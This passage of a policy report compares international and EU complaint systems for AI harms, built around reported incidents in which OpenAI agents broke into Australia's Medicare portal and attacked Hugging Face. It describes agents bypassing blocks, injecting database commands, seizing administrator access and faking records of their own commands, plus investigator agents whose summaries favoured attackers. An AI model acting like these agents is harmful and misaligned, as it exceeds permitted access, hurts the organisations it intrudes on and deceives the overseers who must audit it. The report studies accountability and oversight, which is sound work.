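The litigation has been even slower. The General Court held that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step, and that WhatsApp should challenge the final Irish decision in the Irish courts, where it had also brought a case. The Court of Justice disagreed because the Board's decision had left the Irish authority no choice on the points it covered. Seven years after the inquiry began, the General Court still had to consider whether the Board was right. The Court of Justice's ruling is fair to companies, since the body that decides against them should have to defend its reasons. It will probably also make cases longer, because companies can now litigate in both the EU's courts and a national court.

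### Complaints about ChatGPT

OpenAI had no main office in the EU when ChatGPT launched, so any national data protection authority could act against it. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had given people more information about how it used their data, provided a way to object to its use in training, and added an age check.

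The formal case took much longer. In December 2024 the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The most lasting result of the Italian action may therefore be the changes OpenAI made in April 2023 to return to the Italian market.

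OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users in February 2024, which gave the Irish authority the lead on later conduct. That April, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland in September, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

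That month noyb filed another complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children. The group directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office did not really make decisions about the model. If authorities accepted this argument, a developer could not choose its regulator simply by opening an office and changing its terms of service.

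These complaints could proceed because ChatGPT handles personal data. The GDPR would be much less useful after an attack like the one on the Medicare portal, which reportedly gave access to aggregate statistics. It could apply if an AI agent copied patient records in France, but the data protection authority would decide only whether the company had protected and used the data lawfully, not whether it had developed a dangerous model too quickly.

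### Delay and dependence on the lead authority

Max Schrems, who founded noyb, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The case went to the Court of Justice twice. In July 2022 the Irish authority drafted an order to suspend the transfers but proposed no fine. Other authorities objected, and the Board required one. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, almost ten years after the complaint.

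Critics say such cases show that Ireland is too slow and too lenient with companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. The two drafts partly support the charge of leniency. The Irish authority can reply that it is the main regulator for many of the world's largest technology companies, and that its decisions have to survive well-funded appeals. The annulled Italian fine shows the risk of acting alone and more quickly.

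The EU has responded to the complaints about delay with rules that, from April 2027, will normally give a lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. In January 2025, the General Court ruled that the Board can require a lead authority to widen its investigation. The Irish authority had argued that this would interfere with its independence.

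Other authorities can also act without waiting for the lead authority. Under Article 66, an authority can take emergency measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the Board to make them permanent. Norway did this in July 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising without consent. In October the Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

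The Irish authority has also moved quickly. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok model, and X agreed to suspend this within days. A temporary suspension like this could matter more than the final decision in an AI complaint, since the developer may have replaced the model by the time the case ends.

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models, so supervision does not depend on a national lead authority. But this replaces 27 possible enforcers with one. If the Commission is too busy or too cautious to act against a developer, no national authority can object to its draft decision or take the case to a vote.

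### Why the home state's consent is unnecessary

The Commission and the data protection authorities do not need a state's consent because they are judging companies in the market they regulate. The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (text from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

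The United States therefore has no vote and cannot block appointments. If OpenAI refused to pay a fine, the authorities could pursue its European assets, and the Commission could restrict its models. OpenAI could avoid future restrictions by leaving the EU, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people.

EU decisions are much harder to enforce against companies that do not depend on the EU market. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. An AI developer that sold nothing in Europe could make the same argument.

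If a company doesn't need the EU market, regulators can sometimes reach it through other companies that do. In 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it from their German app stores. Removal could limit DeepSeek's sales, but people could still download its freely available models and run them elsewhere.

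A developer's home state can also apply political pressure. In December 2025 the US trade representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's treatment of American technology firms. The Commission does not need American consent to restrict a model, but it has to consider how the United States might respond. A smaller country with similar laws would be more vulnerable to such pressure and would have less to offer a developer.

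Market access can also change a home state's behaviour. After the Court of Justice struck down the legal basis for many data transfers in 2020, American companies needed the Commission to approve a new arrangement so that they could keep moving data lawfully and cheaply. This gave the United States a reason to make concessions in the negotiations that followed. In October 2022 President Biden limited intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data and created a procedure through which Europeans could complain. The Commission approved the arrangement in July 2023, so Meta never had to stop its transfers. An AI complaints body might get similar concessions if access to a large market depended on how well the home state supervised its developers.

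## Draft treaties and proposals for AI: who would judge a complaint

The European Union can decide complaints about foreign AI developers because those companies want access to its market. Several groups of researchers have proposed global arrangements, but they have generally written more about limits and inspections than about what happens when one government accuses another of breaking the rules.

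The fullest dispute clause is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that it could plausibly cause human extinction. They do not expect governments to sign the agreement soon, and offer it as a goal to work towards.

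### What a government could complain about

The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The agreement also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

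These limits would make some complaints fairly simple to prove. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, Article II presumes that it was trying to build superintelligence, so the complainant does not have to prove the developer's intent. A government could also complain that another had punished a whistleblower, since members must protect people who report violations.

But the agreement has no general rule against harming people abroad. If an agent running on a lawfully trained model broke into a foreign computer, the victim's government might have no grounds for a complaint under the agreement.

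### How Article XI would handle a complaint

Only member governments can complain under Article XI, and only about each other. A company can neither bring a case nor answer one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The complainant notifies the respondent, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who runs the agreement's technical body.
2. The respondent acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and answers it within five days.
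3. If the answer does not resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to help adjudicate it. It can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site.
4. The Council shares relevant information. It may ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it chooses what to do about it.

Scher and colleagues modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved the deadline to five days, which they suggest may still be too long. They hope the process will be fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before using force. But the deadlines cover only the respondent's replies, so the Council could take months to rule without breaking Article XI.

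After finding a violation, the Council can require more monitoring or restrictions, or make the respondent give up AI hardware. These measures appear to be binding. The Council can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military force, but individual governments decide whether to act. Article XI does not mention compensation.

It does not mention independent judges, a hearing or written reasons either. The Council consists of governments, so a respondent with a seat would help judge its own case, as respondents did in GATT's early working parties. Scher and colleagues describe Article XI as a process for consultation and clarification, which may explain why it gives so little detail. That justification is weaker because the Council could also take away a country's AI hardware.

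### Whether the United States or China could block a finding

Either country could almost certainly block a finding against itself. The Council starts with only these two members, and neither Article III nor Article XI requires an accused member to step aside. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus". Article II does not define "proactive", so a complainant could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and does not need consensus. Even then, a Council of two has no obvious way to decide when its members disagree.

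The summary also suggests that the Council could serve as a neutral arbitrator. That might work for a dispute between two smaller countries in which neither China nor the United States had a stake. If China accused the United States, each would have one vote and nobody could break the tie. The Trail Smelter tribunal avoided this problem by having a Belgian chairman.

If the United States or China were the accused, it could also stop the case earlier by blocking a challenge inspection, which needs consensus in the Council too. Once the Council approves an inspection, the accused country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another member can search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and a country normally has to accept no more than 20 inspections a year.

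Other countries could complain but not vote, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. The Council could amend the agreement, including the dispute clause, without the other members' consent. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without those two countries, and that a small Council can adapt more quickly. They would allow the Council to expand, but under a consensus rule each new member could also block findings.

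*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has almost the same Article XI but a very different Council.

| | MIRI's November 2025 agreement | Version accompanying the book |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected countries |
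| Vote needed for a finding | Consensus, on the most likely reading | Majority |
| Vote needed for an inspection | Consensus | Majority, or eight of 15 |
| Can an accused member block a finding alone? | Almost certainly | No |
| Who receives information about declared training runs? | The technical body, the United States and China | The treaty's agency, and all members if it finds a violation |
| Who can amend the main text? | The Council, by consensus | All members, if none objects |

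In the book's version, an accused Council member could still vote on its own case. To stop an inspection, it would need seven other members to vote against the inspection or abstain. This rule is much better for complainants, which would probably make the United States and China less willing to accept it. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text only as an illustration.

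### Force without a finding

Article XII lets a government act without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. It can sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the facility, even in a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, the government should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

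The Council reviews the action afterwards and can use its Article XI powers against a government that used unnecessary or disproportionate force. Ruling that a government did so would presumably also need consensus, so the United States or China could bomb a data centre and then block the ruling, while a smaller country that did the same could face penalties. The snapback clause on Iran also needed no prior finding, but it led to sanctions rather than an attack.

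Scher and colleagues argue that governments will attack AI projects they consider dangerous regardless of a treaty's terms, so a treaty should at least set limits on such attacks. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which the Security Council had not authorised. They have a point, but promising in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression could make attacks more likely.

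The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to self-defence in response to an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers reject pre-emptive self-defence, and a country outside the agreement has not accepted the draft's broader version of it.

A respondent could not easily escape a complaint by leaving the treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and let the other parties remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be a target afterwards. The seabed mining system has no comparable rules, which is one reason The Metals Company could turn to American law instead.

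### Certifying home states

Trade restrictions would be a safer way to put pressure on a home state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country had adopted, and could enforce, minimum safety standards for non-military AI. In one version, countries would have to license their large developers and data centres, as well as models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations.

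Participating countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Air safety already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. The United States can then ban airlines from countries that fall short. Governments want their airlines to fly to America, so the UN agency does not have to punish anyone.

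The plan relies on audits more than complaints. A home state would be accountable for its supervision of developers, and the organisation would decide whether the state deserved a certificate. A break-in abroad would presumably count as evidence of poor supervision, but the state's loss of its certificate would not compensate the victim. Trager and colleagues also recommend new national liability laws, partly because victims of many AI harms may struggle to establish standing in American courts.

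The proposal leaves the voting rule open. The options it discusses include weighted votes, permanent board seats and consensus, and it says consensus tends to favour powerful states. It also suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. If that board decided on certification by consensus, the United States could block the withdrawal of its own certificate, whatever its developers did.

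The best idea in the plan is that a country could have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. If another country lost its certificate, the restrictions would then apply automatically unless governments cooperated to prevent them. This resembles reverse consensus, but it applies to enforcement instead of the ruling. This condition would also help small countries, which have little leverage on their own.

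Automatic restrictions would be much harder to use against the United States than against a minor AI producer. Companies and governments in many countries rely on American models and chips, so those governments would have a strong reason to repeal the restrictions before they took effect. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one major market left the system, others could weaken or abandon it as a result. An uncertified country might also challenge the import bans at the WTO.

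Evidence would be another problem. National regulators would deal directly with developers, which would reduce the risk of foreign inspectors stealing trade secrets. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. But the organisation would probably depend on American regulators for much of its information about American developers, and those regulators would be reporting on their own performance.

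### The WTO as a model

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would let many more people complain. It recommends international mediation and arbitration that would give governments, companies, researchers and the public a binding way to settle disputes. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who is also a co-author of the certification plan, led the project.

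The report cites the WTO's dispute system as a model of clear rules and transparent procedures. The comparison is useful, but only governments can bring WTO cases, so a procedure open to the public would be more like the complaints system under EU data protection law. The report also credits the WTO with making trade efficient, fair and orderly, a description that fit its dispute system better before the Appellate Body stopped working.

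The recommendation does not specify who would appoint the arbitrators, how they would vote or whether a company would have to accept a case. Another recommendation calls for decisions by consensus. If governments also had to adopt the arbitrators' rulings by consensus, the loser could block them, as it could under GATT. The interim appeal arrangement that China and the EU use at the WTO would be a better model, because its awards bind the parties without a vote.

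The report also cites the York–Antwerp Rules, which shipowners and cargo owners use to share the loss when a crew sacrifices cargo to save a ship. Similar rules could divide the cost of an AI incident between the developer and the companies that use its model. But the shipping rules apply because the parties include them in their contracts, and the victim of a break-in usually has no contract with the developer.

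For the longer term, the World Internet Conference report suggests a UN platform with a General Assembly mandate and oversight powers. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the Assembly could create the platform over American objections, but its vote could not give the platform compulsory jurisdiction over the United States. The report therefore relies on later treaties to create binding duties.

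Contributors to the project came from Chinese AI companies including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Their participation suggests that arbitration is acceptable to discuss in China, though it does not commit the companies to it. Agreement on enforcement may be harder to reach, because the report criticises export controls as a threat to international cooperation, while both MIRI's agreement and the certification plan depend on them.

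### What governments have already agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Under Article 29, governments that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The treaty's Conference of the Parties can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one. The complaining government therefore cannot obtain a binding finding unless the other government agrees to one.

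The treaty gives individuals somewhat more. Article 14 requires governments to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, including a way to complain to the competent authorities. These are national authorities, so a foreign victim might still have to rely on the developer's home state. The treaty also lets each government choose how to address risks from private companies not acting for the state, and it largely exempts research and development.

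China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it launched a year later. It could not hear a complaint against the United States unless the country joined or accepted the case. For complaints about Chinese developers, the most important question would be whether China accepted compulsory jurisdiction.

Other proposals would build an international system more gradually. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has published a proposal for a framework convention on AI. Under such a convention, governments usually agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later. This approach is easier to start, but if the complaints procedure were in an optional protocol, a developer's home state could join the convention and refuse the protocol.

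Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky want to base international AI regulation on people's rights not to be harmed, with cases starting in national courts. Victims would then not need their governments to take up their claims, but they would still need evidence from the developer and a court whose judgment they could enforce. A leak of aggregate statistics might also seriously alarm a government without violating anyone's rights.

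### Keeping up with AI

A dispute about a model can easily last longer than the model is in use. MIRI's agreement addresses this partly by letting the technical body pause a training run when monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. In an urgent case, the Director-General can also change the training limits immediately, for up to 30 days. These powers would be more useful in an emergency than Article XI, because nobody would have to win a dispute first. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could probably cancel a pause that affected an American developer.

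Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond faster than an international inspectorate could. That is plausible if the developer's home state wants to act, but it does not help when the complaint is that the home state has done nothing. The World Internet Conference report proposes emergency procedures through which governments could jointly suspend dangerous experiments or halt the use of a model. It would need a rule for what happens when the home state refuses.

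All these plans also face the objection that powerful governments do not want them. MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until a crisis or public pressure suddenly makes them possible. It suggests that the United States and China start with limited transparency and secure communication channels, then notify each other of major training runs and jointly test ways to verify limits. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

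## One complaint under each system: standing, evidence, speed and remedy

In the hypothetical comparison below, every system from GATT to the draft AI treaties can hear complaints about AI agents, and Australia takes its complaint about the Medicare portal to each of them. In this scenario, the United States has also joined the treaty-based systems, and the rules require developers to keep their agents out of other people's computers and home states to supervise them. For the EU rows, the server is assumed to be in the EU. The times come from real cases on other subjects, so they are only a rough guide.

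| System | Complainant | Respondent | Consent needed | Fact-finder | Time to a finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT or WTO panel | Australia | United States | Given on joining, though under GATT the respondent could still stop a case | Trade experts, who can ask for documents | 22 months in the clean energy case | Better supervision in future, or retaliation |
| Trail-style arbitration | Australia | United States | A new treaty for this dispute | A tribunal with its own scientists | Three years to the first award, nearly six to the last | Money and permanent operating conditions |
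| Seabed Disputes Chamber | Australia | United States, as sponsor | Given on joining | Judges | No final judgment yet in a contested case | Damages, if poor supervision caused the harm |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Australia | United States | Given on joining | International inspectors | About five days to reach the site, with no deadline for a verdict | Loss of voting rights, but no compensation |
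| IAEA safeguards | None needed | United States | Given on joining | The agency's inspectors | About six years in Iran's case | Referral to the Security Council |
| OECD contact point | Australia or any interested person | OpenAI | None, but OpenAI can refuse to take part | Officials who cannot demand records | 29 months on average for accepted cases | Recommendations |
| Bangladesh-style arbitration | Anyone the contract covers | OpenAI | OpenAI's, in advance | Arbitrators who can order documents | Both cases settled, after 15 and 17 months | Money and orders that courts can enforce |
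| EU AI Office | Companies that build on the model; others can only send information | OpenAI | None | Officials who can demand documents and test the model | No finding in nearly four months of enforcement | Fines and limits on the model |
| EU data protection | People whose data OpenAI misused, so probably nobody | OpenAI | None | A national authority | 32 months in the WhatsApp case | Fines and orders to change practices |
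| MIRI's draft treaty | Australia | United States | Given on joining | A technical body that reports to the Council | Five days for a reply, with no deadline for a finding | More monitoring or loss of AI hardware |
| Certification of home states | None needed | United States | Given on joining | Auditors | Not specified | Loss of the certificate, then of trade |

### Accusing the company or its home state

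A case against the United States would need more evidence than one against OpenAI, because Australia would need government records as well as the company's to prove poor supervision.

Some systems would also reject the case as too small. The Trail tribunal required serious injury. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor", so Australia would probably lose under the Trail test even if everyone agreed on the facts. An OECD contact point has no such threshold.

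Australia's losses were mostly the cost of responding. It set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency, and decided to move the portal's data to a newer site. Australia could recover these costs through arbitration under a contract if the contract provided for it. The Trail tribunal refused to compensate the American government for the cost of its investigation, and Australia would receive no money under most of the other systems in the table.

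Australia obtained promises from OpenAI without any tribunal. According to The Straits Times, Kwon said at the hearing on 6 October, 26 days after OpenAI's email, that the company would notify victims immediately, update them regularly and monitor new models more closely during training. A complaints body could hardly have got those promises sooner, but it could check whether OpenAI kept them.

### The disputed facts of the Medicare case

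Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks on the portal, but *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that it may not have needed to. An upgrade in March 2025 had added a login page but also let guests in automatically, and archived copies of the site's code show that the site sent statistics queries to the guest entrance. The files that the agent "wrote to the server" might have been chart images, which the portal had created for every chart request since at least 2018. When the article appeared on 25 September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

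OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which later became public, supports the government's account more than the archive does. Information Age quotes OpenAI as writing that the agent ran instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files, and created and read back a small test file. That does not sound like a chart image. But the agent could have come in through the open guest entrance and then exploited a flaw, so both accounts may be partly right.

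Services Australia checked OpenAI's description against its own server logs. Server logs can show which requests arrived, but not what instructions OpenAI gave the agent, how the agent reasoned about the refusals, or where else it went that day. Australia needed OpenAI for those facts. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence" but had no obligation to provide either.

Outsiders can sometimes supply part of the missing evidence. Marles had called agents' contact with three other Australian sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, "entirely normal". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used public web-scanning records to argue that agents it linked to OpenAI had been probing the institute's site in May and June. Martin reports that the techniques these agents used on their various targets included inserting database commands into web requests, a standard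 hacking method. A fact-finder who heard only from Australia and OpenAI might never have learned of this.

### What outside investigators could see at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack provides the best evidence of how much outsiders can learn from a cooperative developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI did not pay METR but gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

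OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

They also could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances.

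The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded what the agents did next. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

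That later break-in also affects the evidence, because agents had administrator rights on the system hosting the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but could not rule it out.

The investigators' understanding changed a lot as OpenAI gave them more data. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To test whether the set was complete, they took 15 messages about the attack, looked in the set for the agents that had written them, and found three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it had picked with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. The agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the activity on the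 board.

The investigators learned that some agents had successfully faked records of their own commands only after receiving the larger set. They estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all those they found were small and obvious tests. A tribunal that accepted a developer's first selection of records could easily have missed the fakes.

The three investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The investigators' agents made mistakes, wrote summaries that sometimes favored the attackers, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing. A tribunal would do better to use a different company's model, although the developer might object to a competitor's software reading its records.

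OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

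Its findings about the agents' behaviour seem fairly reliable for the period that OpenAI chose, but they are much less useful for deciding whether OpenAI was careless. METR reports that heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, and that OpenAI paused some tests while it investigated, then approved a restart on 7 July. The attack began four days later. A complainant would want to know who approved the restart and what they knew, but the agreement excluded OpenAI's handling of the problem.

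OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising the company under investigation. One commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB can demand records, and it lets manufacturers contribute expertise without controlling the final report, but American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI investigator might need a similar rule to get frank answers, in which case victims would have to prove their claims separately.

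### Experts, missing records and trade secrets

International courts have dealt with this problem before. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice appointed naval experts, who visited the area and concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed mines being laid. In 1949 the Court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory, provided the evidence left no reasonable doubt.

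A tribunal for AI could reason similarly. Its experts might test whether a developer's monitoring would have detected an agent's behaviour, and the tribunal could then decide what the developer must have known. This would be more reliable than asking the developer's staff what they noticed.

A tribunal can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that records a party withholds would have hurt its case. Judges have been reluctant to do this. In the mines case, Britain refused to produce some naval orders, and the Court drew no such inference. In 1999 the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that panels had this power, but they let stand a panel's refusal to use it against Canada, which had withheld details of financing for aircraft sales.

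With AI, the agent itself might have caused the gaps in the records. Most of the transcripts METR examined were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted. It would be harsh to treat every gap as evidence against the developer. But only the developer can store logs where its agents cannot reach them, so it should normally bear the risk if it doesn't. It should bear more of that risk if it deletes records after learning of a complaint. Early disclosure could count in its favour. Head Topics reports that Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report incidents promptly.

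Complainants also cannot ask for everything, because there may be too much to read. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. A small company could not have read that much material, and neither could Australia. American judges faced a smaller version of this problem when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. A tribunal's experts could similarly choose the sample and the search terms, and check for completeness as METR did.

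The tribunal could protect trade secrets by letting its experts see everything while the parties see only a summary. If a party needed more detail to answer the case, the tribunal could show the records to that party's outside lawyers, who would have to keep them secret. American courts often use this arrangement for software code. The tribunal should decide what to remove from the published decision after hearing from the developer. It could keep details of a security flaw secret until the victim had fixed it.

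The complainant may want secrecy too. According to Information Age's account of documents released to parliament, the head of information security at Services Australia planned in September to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Both sides therefore had reasons to keep quiet while other organisations might have been exposed to the same agents. A complaints body should be able to warn those organisations even if neither party wants it to.

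### Cases that outlast the models

Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026) reported the successor's release on 1 September, 84 days later. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks after that, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). If a developer released a major model every 12 weeks, it would release about eight during a 22-month trade case, about ten during an average accepted OECD complaint, and five during a 15-month arbitration.

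Fact-finding can be much faster. METR published its report 28 days after agreeing on the questions. The Australian government announced its taskforce on 24 September and published the recommendations 47 days later. Neither METR nor the taskforce had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a rule or give it a full chance to defend itself, steps that take up much of the time in a legal case. A complaints body could publish the facts within a month or two and rule on responsibility later.

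It could also use interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights while the case is pending. The International Court of Justice usually asks whether it probably has jurisdiction, whether the claimed right is plausible, and whether irreparable harm could occur before its final decision. It can act quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the Court ordered a stay the next day. Arizona executed him anyway. Two years later the Court held that such orders are binding.

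The systems in the table differ widely in how quickly they can act. WTO panels cannot issue interim orders. The Seabed Disputes Chamber issued its first interim order in a contested case within weeks of NORI's application, and the European Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market before formal proceedings begin. In commercial arbitration, the International Chamber of Commerce can appoint an emergency arbitrator, who normally has 15 days to decide. A contract with an AI developer could include the same procedure.

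Australia learned of the Medicare breach nearly three months too late to stop the agent. An interim order could still have made OpenAI preserve its logs and warn other victims. It could also have made OpenAI preserve the model and let experts run it in isolation, which would have avoided the problem METR faced. A stricter order might have kept similar agents off the internet until OpenAI could monitor them in real time. OpenAI has since introduced an alarm for unexpected internet use, and Kwon said the alarm let the company warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

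An order to preserve records costs the developer little, so a tribunal could grant one almost automatically. An order to stop a training run could cost the developer millions of dollars and help its competitors, even if the complaint later failed. A complainant seeking to stop a run should therefore have to show a continuing danger, and the order should expire after a few weeks unless the tribunal renews it. Some arbitration rules also let the tribunal require the complainant to put up money to cover the developer's losses if the order proves unjustified. That would discourage tactical requests, but a victim with little money might not be able to pay.

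### Companies, users and rivals as complainants

If only governments can complain, many incidents will never reach a complaints body. Even in Australia, a briefing for ministers said the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. A small company in the same position would have little chance of persuading a government to act. Many of the 100 or more organisations OpenAI had notified by October might have had a claim but no government willing to bring it.

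Users and researchers could also bring useful evidence, as the work on the portal's archived code shows. But the body could receive more complaints than it can handle, because millions of people use these models and contact points already struggle with complaints that people write with AI. The body could group similar complaints and investigate one of them first.

Competitors are the hardest case. A company might complain to delay a rival's release, embarrass it before a large contract or see its research. But it may also be one of the few organisations able to judge whether the rival's safeguards were reasonable. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own conversation records for similar behaviour, so its staff would know what a thorough search involves. Anthropic's agents have hacked other organisations too, so it might be careful about accusing OpenAI,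 which could complain in return.

Rival states have similar motives and more resources. China could file complaint after complaint to slow American developers or learn about their models, and the United States could do the same to Chinese developers. A complaints body could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's safeguards against abusive requests, or set a yearly limit like the one on inspections in MIRI's draft. A limit is simple, but a hostile government could use up a shared one and leave nothing for real victims, so each complainant would need its own.

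Most systems that accept complaints from private parties filter them early, as OECD contact points do with their initial assessments. At the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, staff can refuse to register a claim that is clearly outside the centre's jurisdiction, and a respondent can ask the arbitrators to dismiss a claim that obviously has no legal merit. The WTO has no comparable filter and leaves governments to judge whether a case is worth bringing.

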